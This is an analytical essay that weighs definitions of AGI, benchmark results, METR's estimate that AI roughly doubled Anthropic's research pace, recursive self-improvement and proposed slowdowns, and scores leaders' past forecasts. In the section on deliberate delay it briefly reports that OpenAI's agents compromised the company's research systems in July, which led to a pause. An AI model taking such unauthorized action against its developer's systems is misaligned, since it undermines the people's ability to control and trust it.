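OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Solving a famous math problem does little to meet that definition, because very few people earn their living by proving theorems.

Physical work is the largest obstacle. If jobs that need a body make up 40% of economically valuable work, and AI can't yet do any of them better than people, then AI would have to outperform people at more than five-sixths of the rest to reach a majority of all such work. That is a lot to claim for OpenAI's Astra, which often fails at operating ordinary software.

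Figures on workplace AI use are consistent with this but are weaker evidence, because the charter's definition is about what a system can do, not how widely people use it. Todd reports that people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and that there have been no large effects on employment or the size of the economy. The fairest conclusion is that nobody has shown that AI meets the definition, and that it clearly doesn't if physical work counts in full.

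Greg Brockman welcomed journalists to the "AGI era" in September. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, and quotes Brockman saying "I think we're there." Unlike the charter's definition, this one mentions neither work nor autonomy. A model could be smarter than most people in conversation and still be unable to run a small shop for a month, so Brockman's claim is easier to defend than a claim to have met the charter's definition would be.

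The abilities outsiders can test may also differ from those OpenAI's staff see. Constantin reports that both versions of Astra block its most advanced hacking abilities, so the public cannot check how well the unrestricted model does security testing, which is valuable work.

Altman's forecast for the end of 2026 uses a third standard, which is whatever OpenAI would call AGI. His comments on Astra suggest what he is looking for. He expected it to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", and called that "a very AGI-like thing", according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*. TIME had watched 16 agents work together on a research-level mathematics problem in a demonstration for customers. If invention is the main test, OpenAI could reasonably say it has passed, but outsiders have no way to test the forecast.

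### Powerful AI

Amodei's definition has six parts, and the systems of late 2026 meet some of them. AI can prove unsolved theorems, one of his examples of what powerful AI should do. The 10,000 OpenAI agents that worked on Navier–Stokes are also a small version of his "country of geniuses", since the copies worked together on a single task. He specified millions of copies, so OpenAI's group was at most a hundredth of that size.

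The conditions about ordinary work are further from being met. Powerful AI has to use a computer more skillfully than the most capable people, and a model that fails a quarter of its software tasks doesn't meet that standard. Powerful AI also has to finish jobs that last days or weeks. According to Todd, METR's measure of the length of task AI can complete with 80% reliability had reached three hours by April 2026 and seemed on track to reach about six hours, less than one working day, by the end of the year.

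Amodei's doubts were about tasks whose results a computer can't check. An 88-hour mathematical project doesn't contradict them, because a computer can check a proof. An agent that spends two weeks organizing a conference, however, may not discover that guests have no rooms until they complain.

Amodei did not speak in September as though powerful AI had arrived. He argued that a slowdown would be worthwhile if it gained "even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability", according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). He didn't equate those critical levels with powerful AI, but he implied that models had not yet reached them.

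### The Einstein test and being smarter than anyone

Nobody has run the Einstein test on a large enough model. Hassabis's broader definition is easier to judge. A system with all the cognitive abilities of the brain would have to learn continually, and Altman said in July that OpenAI's best model still could not do this.

The mathematical results are still relevant to the test. A new discovery is in some ways better evidence than repeating one of Einstein's, because the model couldn't have learned the answer from a textbook. But people had chosen the problem and stated it precisely, so the result doesn't show the ability to ask good new questions, which Hassabis thinks is missing.

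The dispute over credit also suggests that the Einstein test would be hard to run cleanly. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, and the company had to argue that those prompts could not have influenced its model. Ruling out every trace of relativity in a century of books would be harder than ruling out a leak from two months of one person's work.

Musk's threshold, AI smarter than any human, is untestable until he says what "smarter" means. AI passed it in 2026 by some measures, since no mathematician in history has resolved famous problems at the rate djbinder counted. It is still far short by other measures. Marcus points out that AI still makes things up when it has no reason to and does not write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. At the end of 2024 he listed ten challenges for AI, and on 2 September 2026 he wrote that he thought the number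 solved was still "approximately zero". OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution six days later. The list is still useful for testing a claim that AI surpasses humans in every field, because one unsolved challenge shows that the claim isn't true yet.

Some news reports soften Musk's forecast that AI will do "anything digital" at a superhuman level. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* describes AI that will "match or exceed" people in nearly all digital work, including coding, research, legal work and design. If people were still better at writing comedy at the end of 2027, Musk's own forecast would be wrong, but the newspaper's version could still be right.

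### Those who say AGI is already here

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told investors on a call on 26 August 2026 that AGI had been achieved for many tasks, according to 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026). TIME published its interview with Altman the same day. Huang saw little point in arguing about it further, since the industry had not agreed on what intelligence is, let alone how to measure AGI.

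Huang's qualifier "for many tasks" changes the meaning of AGI a good deal, because AGI is supposed to be general. He seems to mean that AI is now good enough to employ. He predicted that Nvidia might soon need only about 40,000 human employees, working with 400,000 or even 4 million digital ones.

His evidence was Nvidia's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. In this test, an AI agent plays an unfamiliar game on a 64-by-64 grid, with a few buttons and no explanation of the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the first may take five moves while the sixth takes fifty.

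Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% without help. Nvidia left the model unchanged and built software around it. One part kept a lasting record of what the agent had learned, so that it didn't repeat its mistakes when it ran out of room in its context window. Another detected when the agent seemed to be repeating itself without making progress and pushed it toward a different strategy. With these additions, the score rose to 100%.

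Any definition of AGI raises the question of whether the "system" is the model alone or the model with external notes. A model that cannot retain what it learned the day before would fail Hassabis's standard, but the same model might do better with good notes. People also rely on notes, though they can learn without them.

Chollet, who created the test, objected about three hours after Nvidia's announcement. He said the company had reached 100% on the public demonstration games, which was not the same as 100% on the benchmark. Engineers can tune their software to the public games, so hidden games are a better test of whether an agent can cope with something new.

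Siegler questioned Brockman's claim that AGI was here by asking why his computer still could not get his mother home from the airport. This does not refute Huang's claim, because Huang never said that AI could do every task. It is a stronger objection to Brockman's, since a system that is generally smarter than humans should be able to rebook a flight and order a taxi.

### Measuring AGI on a scale

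Huang was right that there is no agreed measure of AGI, but researchers have proposed some. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and turns that definition into a score from 0% to 100%.

Their method borrows from psychology. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which draws on about a century of research with human tests, divides intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning and memory. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten of these, gave each a weight of 10%, and tested AI models on narrower skills within each one. They left out physical skills. These are the scores they gave two OpenAI models, each out of 10:

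| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total rose by 30 points in a little over two years. It would be a poor forecast to extend that line to 100%, which it would reach around 2028 or 2029, close to Hassabis's date, because not every ability has improved. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, the same as GPT-4. A model that still couldn't do this could score at most 90%, however good it became at everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a model would be badly impaired, like a person with amnesia, so a high total can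 be misleading.

The equal weights are also open to dispute. An employer might care far more about accurate recall than about hearing, and different weights would change GPT-5's total even if the model stayed the same. But the separate scores are useful even to someone who rejects the total. Altman and Hassabis, who both consider continual learning essential, could use them to check whether a new model had made progress on it.

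The paper scored no model later than GPT-5. The systems of late 2026 would presumably score higher on vision and reasoning, but they could not score higher on mathematics, where GPT-5 already had full marks. The scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so a system that solves a Millennium Prize problem gets the same 10 as one that can do calculus homework. The score can therefore show how close AI has come to matching people, but even 100% would not show that it had surpassed them.

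## Whether AI can do the remaining research itself

An AI system that doesn't meet any definition of AGI can still bring AGI closer by speeding up the remaining research. Altman and Amodei both count on this when they forecast short timelines. Hassabis mentions it too, but gives more weight to abilities that today's models lack, such as continual learning, and to experiments that take time no matter how clever the experimenter is. Musk bases his forecast mostly on hardware growth.

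### The feedback loop

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea that AI could design better AI to the mathematician Irving John Good, a colleague of Alan Turing. In 1965, Good imagined a machine that far outdid people at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine would design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

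Good's loop starts only after a machine has surpassed people. The one that AI companies describe starts earlier, with models that are merely useful assistants:

1. A company trains a model that can write code and run experiments.
2. Its researchers hand over part of their work and test more ideas each month.
3. They build the best ideas into the next model, which arrives sooner or is better than it would have been.
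4. That model takes over more of the work, and the cycle repeats at a faster pace.

In recursive self-improvement, AI helps build better AI, and people do less of the work with each round. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

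Salvaggio asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. At present it has to include OpenAI's staff, because they still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, according to the company's September 2026 post *Research acceleration*. The name is therefore a little misleading, but the loop can still speed up research with people in it.

Suppose that some threshold is four years of research away at the old pace. If AI doubles the pace and then never improves it again, the wait falls to two years. In a loop, each stretch of progress also makes the next one faster. Here the pace starts at double and rises by one more multiple of the old pace after every quarter of the work:

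| Part of the work | Pace | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 2 times the old pace | 6 months |
| Second quarter | 3 times | 4 months |
| Third quarter | 4 times | 3 months |
| Last quarter | 5 times | 2.4 months |

The total is about 15 months, assuming that the last quarter is no harder than the first. If good ideas became harder to find as quickly as the models improved, the wait would stay at two years.

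### What a bottleneck does to the loop

AI can make researchers faster without making their computers faster, so Amdahl's law, which Amodei mentioned to Patel, limits the gain. If half of the four years is spent waiting for experiments to run, and nothing can shorten the wait, researchers who work ten times as fast still need about two years and two months.

The picture changes if faster thinkers can get more out of each experiment, for instance by choosing better ones or testing ideas on smaller models. Economists often represent this with a formula in which progress depends on the square root of labor multiplied by the square root of computing power. With the computing power held fixed, the two assumptions give very different waits:

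| Speed of researchers | Waiting time is fixed | Thinking can partly replace experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Old speed | 4 years | 4 years |
| 2 times | 3 years | 2 years 10 months |
| 10 times | 2 years 2 months | 1 year 3 months |
| 100 times | 2 years | 5 months |

At a modest speed-up, the assumptions give nearly the same predictions, so early experience with AI assistants can't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Labor could readily replace computing power in one of their statistical models, but hardly at all in the other, which accounted for the growing size of the leading AI models. Their data also end before AI agents were doing much of the research.

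In a September post, OpenAI called computing power a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Its researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company also had far more computing power than before, so AI can't account for the whole increase.

Slow experiments in biology are less of an obstacle to this loop than they seem, because AI research happens on computers and a model doesn't need to grow cells to test a better way of training its successor. Slow experiments matter more if the threshold includes the kind of new science Hassabis has in mind.

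### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop is already working comes from METR, whose estimates of task length Amodei has cited. METR examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they didn't try the unreleased models themselves.

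Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, the four-year wait would become 25 months, with a confidence interval of 17 to 32 months.

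Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, which would make the wait 34 months. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR estimated a figure of about 2, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

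METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. If the effects of the different causes add together, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Some doubt about the cause is unavoidable, because a controlled experiment would require a second copy of Anthropic that didn't use Claude.

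The test scores also cover only well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how well they reflect ability in messier work. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this might change soon.

### The missing evidence

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, since a rival could copy whatever had made the research faster.

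The redactions cover intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding for anyone choosing between a short and a long forecast, and it is among the hardest for outsiders to check.

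Anthropic's own public estimate had been lower. In a risk report published in August, the company said AI had sped up the work by a factor of less than two. Brinsa compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and added that the factor might plausibly exceed two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

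Released models had shown much less. In late September the futurist Ramez Naam, a skeptic about recursive self-improvement, published an essay titled *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), which was a fair question at the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when internal systems are included, and even then a doubled pace is well short of an explosion.

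### How much faster the researchers must be

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted text. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than a factor of two.

Cotra starts from the two sources of model improvement, more training compute and better algorithms. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year and compute still does, algorithms must contribute three to raise the total from two to four. Algorithmic progress depends on labor and experiments. Under the square-root formula, tripling algorithmic progress with no extra computers takes nine times as much labor. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and gets a range of about four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten times, because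 faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster.

The tenfold figure is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. But the argument counts against the strictest form of the bottleneck. If waiting for experiments took up half the time and nothing could shorten it, AI could at most have doubled algorithmic progress, whereas METR's central estimate implies that progress nearly tripled.

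In a survey of 101 OpenAI staff, the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. Someone who would give up four people from a team of ten seems to believe that the remaining six, with agents, could do the work of ten without them, a speed-up of about 1.7. The question was hypothetical, and people may value colleagues for more than their output, but 1.7 is still far below 12.

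An estimate based on the amount of code written falls in between. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, cautioned that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. He calculated that coding agents alone had made each researcher more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

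Cotra writes in the subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". That would be by November 2027, sooner than the "early versions" of superintelligence Altman forecasts for 2028. The extrapolation is naive because a single doubling shows that AI is speeding up research but can't show how fast the speed-up itself will grow.

Another extrapolation uses Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research and development that Claude leads. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The measure relies partly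 on Claude's own ratings, and the last tasks to automate are likely to be the hardest. But cautious forecasters have recently underestimated progress. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

METR's result makes Amodei's forecast of one to two years more credible but no earlier. He already expected AI to speed up the work, so halving his forecast because of the result would count the same effect twice. The result is more of a reason to shorten forecasts that extend the old pace in a straight line.

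### Where OpenAI's agents succeed and fail

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up subtitled "The jagged frontier", offers a closer look at the work itself. OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished the tasks that researchers gave them, without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these rates:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
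|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The improvement is large, but better models may not explain all of it. Researchers were handing over a different mix of tasks by October, and they had probably learned which ones the agents were good at.

Success also varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

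These rates are still too low for long projects. If a project has five consecutive tasks, each with a 35% chance of success, an agent would complete all five about once in 200 attempts. People prevent such failures by checking each step and trying again. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI could still announce its automated research intern that month because an intern works under direction. The automated researcher it wants by March 2028 will have to work with far less help.

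People become the bottleneck as the agents improve. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and checking results may be one of them. On 6 October it released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Formal proof-checking software can catch such mistakes in mathematics, but no equivalent software can detect that an experiment was a bad idea.

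Hassabis's objection is mostly about judgment, and OpenAI's evidence on that is mixed. In interviews, its researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". The September post found that high-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents wrote. Researchers said people came up with all the GPT-6 Astra ideas they were asked about, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. This evidence makes the objection that AI only does the coding outdated, though it doesn't prove that AI can choose good research questions.

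In the December interview that 凤凰网 translated, Altman called swarms of agents an additional dimension of the scaling laws. He said ten thousand agents need no leader, don't care who gets the credit, and drop an old approach as soon as they find a better one. That gives them an advantage over a human team when the problem has a clear answer. But if they have poor judgment about which problem to work on, most of their work would be wasted.

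### Easy questions that models still get wrong

Some critics object that today's systems are still unreliable at things any person can do, which is also part of Hassabis's complaint about "jagged intelligence". In vision, for example, *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests models with 2,876 short-answer questions on tasks ranging from reading text in images to counting and tracking objects. The researchers chose tasks that people find easy, whether or not models failed them, and still found consistent weaknesses.

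Many other tests can hide this problem, because their scores mix vision with language, general knowledge and reasoning. A model can sometimes guess the answer from the wording of the question without properly understanding the picture.

Even rare mistakes add up over a long job. An agent that gets 97% of simple steps right will make about 15 mistakes in a day of 500 steps, and it may not notice any of them. It can catch some by running its code, but that won't help much if it has misread a chart.

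Poor vision has a limited effect on the feedback loop, because most AI research consists of code, text and numbers. It is a bigger obstacle to meeting forecasts that require a broad range of abilities. Musk's "anything digital" includes checking a photograph for a missing screw, and Amodei's powerful AI has to use a screen more skillfully than the most capable people. A company could build a very good automated researcher before it had a system that met either standard, and that researcher might then help fix the vision problem.

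### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun thinks the industry is speeding up the wrong research. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist, and left to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that develops a different kind of AI. In October 2024 he said the kind of system he has in mind would take years, if not a decade, to get working. A decade from then would be 2034, well after Hassabis's latest date.

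LeCun argues that a model trained mainly to predict text learns too little about how the world works. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much visual data as the largest language models get from all their text. The child learns that unsupported objects fall, and can plan accordingly. LeCun instead proposes a "world model", which predicts the consequences of actions in abstract form, without predicting every pixel, and uses those predictions to plan. Much like Altman and Hassabis, he also thinks a human-level system needs lasting memory.

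He also argues that a language model's errors accumulate because it writes one piece of text at a time. If each piece has a small chance of taking the answer off course, a longer answer is more likely to go wrong. With a 1% risk at each step, a chain of 100 steps would stay right only about 37% of the time.

Events in 2026 have weakened this second argument. Agents can notice a mistake and go back, and the 88-hour Navier–Stokes project would have been hopeless if errors simply accumulated. His point about the physical world has held up better. Models still struggle with simple visual tasks, and their greatest successes are in mathematics and programming, where text and symbols contain nearly everything they need.

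If LeCun is right, faster research along the present path could reach a dead end sooner. But an agent that writes code and runs experiments can test world models as readily as language models, so it could shorten LeCun's timeline too. How much it would help depends on whether the missing piece is mostly engineering or a new idea. Running ten times as many experiments may do little to produce an idea that nobody has had yet.

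### Deliberate delay

Companies or governments may also choose to slow the research. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman called for AI companies to agree on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, and to have safeguards in place before each increase. Under their proposal, the limits could rise as safety measures and people's own abilities improved.

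On the a16z podcast a week later, Altman discussed the speed of self-improvement. According to Sanders, Altman's confidence that companies could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) without anything going wrong for people was "not super-high". Altman called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" and found the conclusion hard to accept.

A cap on how far AI may surpass people would not change the forecast dates for AGI, but it could push back Musk's date for AI that exceeds all humans combined. A limit on the speed of self-improvement could push back all of these dates.

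Amodei proposed a "speed limit" of his own on the same day as Altman's statement. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic had also postponed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. These delays are short compared with a forecast of one to two years, and work can continue with older models during the 14 days.

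OpenAI's experience in the summer shows how easily research work shifts from a restricted model to others. After its agents compromised its research systems in July, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it restricted Astra to more secure environments. Over the following week, Astra-class models' computing power fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analyzed, but other models took up about 85% of the difference. A limit on one model can therefore slow research much less than it appears to. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has asked for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

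So far, government review has mostly affected release dates. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Pre-release review could delay milestones that require a public launch, but not the one Altman forecast for the end of 2026, which an internal system can meet.

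Most of the other forecasts seem to assume that nobody slows down on purpose. When Altman suggested in February that early versions of superintelligence could arrive by about early 2028, he did not make that conditional on the absence of a deliberate slowdown. Musk's dates depend on chips, electricity and rockets. The reports of Hassabis's October forecast mention no allowance for delay either, although his proposed testing body could coordinate one. Amodei's June forecast depended only on the scaling laws continuing. If the industry gave him the "extra year or two" he asked for in September, his range of mid-2027 to mid-2028 would become mid-2028 to mid-2030. OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated researcher is the clearest exception, because the company restated it in a September post in which it also committed to slow or stop work on any system it could not sufficiently safeguard.

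## How the leaders' earlier forecasts turned out

Three of the leaders made forecasts about AI for 2025. Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by September, Altman thought agents might join the workforce before the end of the year, and Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of the year. Taken literally, Amodei and Musk were wrong, while Altman's forecast is harder to judge. How badly they did depends a lot on how one scores a forecast that comes true late. Hassabis's dates for AGI are all still in the future.

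### AI writing 90% of the code

Amodei made his forecast on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, quotes him in full. "I think we'll be there in three to six months," he said of AI writing 90% of the code. In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it, though a programmer would still decide what to build and how to design it. The six months for the 90% forecast ended on 10 September 2025. He described AI writing all the code only as a possibility, so that remark can't really be proven wrong.

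Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* took the forecast to cover the whole industry's code and found, after six months, that it hadn't come true. The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, whether it had, and the answer began "Grade: F". Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code, and 20 to 25% of the code that companies put into use. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the true share would have to be more than twice the higher estimate for the forecast to hold.

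Amodei has defended a narrower version of his forecast. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and that people thought the forecast had failed because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. Soon afterwards he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

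Redwood Research thought this was still too generous. It estimated in October that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into their shared codebase. Only a minority of teams were at 90%. With single-use scripts included, the share was probably closer to 90%, which may be why people at Anthropic believed the claim.

Anthropic's official figure, in *When AI builds itself*, is that Claude had written more than 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) gives over 90% in its headline but more than 80% in its text. In October, LeMagIT's French headline, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, put Claude's share of its own code at 90%. If that refers to the same kind of code, Anthropic reached 90% between 14 and 19 months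 after Amodei spoke.

Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) gives a fair-minded verdict on Amodei's forecast from outside the industry. Its author had marked the forecast in his calendar a year ahead, expecting to laugh at it. When the day came, he thought Amodei had been wrong mainly because the remark was too facile.

AI's share of code also overstates how much it speeds up engineers. If an engineer still writes her usual 100 lines a day and an agent adds 900 lines of charts and test scripts she would otherwise have skipped, AI writes 90% of the code, but her main work goes no faster. Redwood Research guessed that an AI share of 90% would less than double an engineer's productivity. Anthropic's researchers gave a higher estimate. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of them, the median answer was that they produced four times as much as they would without AI, though Anthropic considered that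 somewhat too high.

In its post, Redwood Research was most bothered that Amodei had called the forecast true when it probably wasn't. Redwood worried that the same thing could happen with powerful AI, which Anthropic had said it expected by early 2027.

### Agents in the workforce

In his January 2025 blog post, Altman wrote that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and "materially change the output of companies". AI Forecast Ledger lists this as "AI agents join the workforce in 2025" and marks it as missed. Its wording omits "may" and "first", both of which make the original forecast easier to meet.

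The best evidence for Altman's forecast comes from Anthropic, a competitor. Anthropic reports that the amount of code each of its engineers merged stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code itself and engineers no longer had to copy and paste its suggestions. This is an agent materially changing a company's output, although Anthropic makes the agent and has every reason to use it.

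Ordinary employers saw much less. Even the 5.7% of work tasks for which people used AI at the end of 2025 includes minor uses, such as an accountant asking a chatbot to reword an email, which is far from doing an employee's job. The agents were also still unreliable. On the most open-ended coding tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, Claude succeeded without correction about 26% of the time in November 2025 and 76% in May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude.

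Agents spread more widely soon afterwards. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* at the start of April that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". On a strict reading of Altman's forecast, agents therefore arrived about 15 months after his post instead of 12, but they were on time if his words "may" and "first" are taken literally.

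### An AI smarter than any human

Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 is the vaguest of the three, but its failure is the least disputed, because he moved the date to 2026 before the deadline.

Test results from the time support the verdict. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the best scores at the end of 2025 were 40.7% on FrontierMath, a set of math problems that almost no one could solve, and 72.6% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks. A system that fails more than a quarter of simple computer tasks is hard to call smarter than any human, though one could argue that solving such difficult math makes it so in a narrow sense.

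### Misses and delays

AI Forecast Ledger tracks eleven prominent predictions and grades each as a hit or a miss once the outcome is clear. As of its 4 September 2026 issue, it had graded five, four of them as misses, including all three forecasts above. The hit was a bet by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI would reach gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think did so in the summer of 2025, scoring 35 out of 42 points.

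One success in five is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because the sample is tiny and the site picks "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be bolder than most. Bad luck may also have played a part. If each of the three leaders' forecasts had an even chance of coming true on time, all three would fail one time in eight if the outcomes were independent. The real odds would be higher, because all three depended on the same technology and so would tend to fail together.

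A pass-or-fail verdict also depends on the test the scorer chooses. The fourth miss is a 2016 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger grades this by the number of radiologists in the United States, which rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That shows that AI did not replace radiologists, but Hinton predicted that it would outperform them, which could happen while hospitals still employ them.

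The annual State of AI Report (2026) has published a longer record of its own forecasts, and its success rate depends on how partly correct predictions are scored. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. The success rate is 48% if only fully correct predictions count and 57% if partly correct ones get half credit.

The other way to grade a late forecast is by its slippage, which is the time the event took as a multiple of the time the forecaster allowed. These are rough figures for the three leaders:

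| Forecast | Time allowed | Time taken | Pass or fail | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code (at Anthropic only) | 6 months at most | 14 to 19 months | Fail | 2.3 to 3.2 |
| Altman: first agents join the workforce | 12 months | 12 to 15 months | Fail, or a pass if read literally | 1 to 1.25 |
| Musk: AI smarter than any one human | 21 months | At least 32 months | Fail | At least 1.5 |

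Amodei's forecast looks worst on this measure, even if we choose the deadline and whose code to count in his favor. If his "three to six months" meant four and a half, his slippage was between 3.1 and 4.2, partly because he allowed so little time. A one-year delay triples a six-month forecast but adds only a tenth to a ten-year one. Musk's slippage will keep growing until the event he forecast happens, and the measure can't describe a forecast that never comes true.

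Each method suits a different reader. A software firm that believed Amodei and stopped hiring in March 2025 would have been short of programmers for a year or more, so the forecast failed for that firm. A government drafting a law that would take three years to pass would have done better to believe him than to believe someone who thought what he predicted would never happen.

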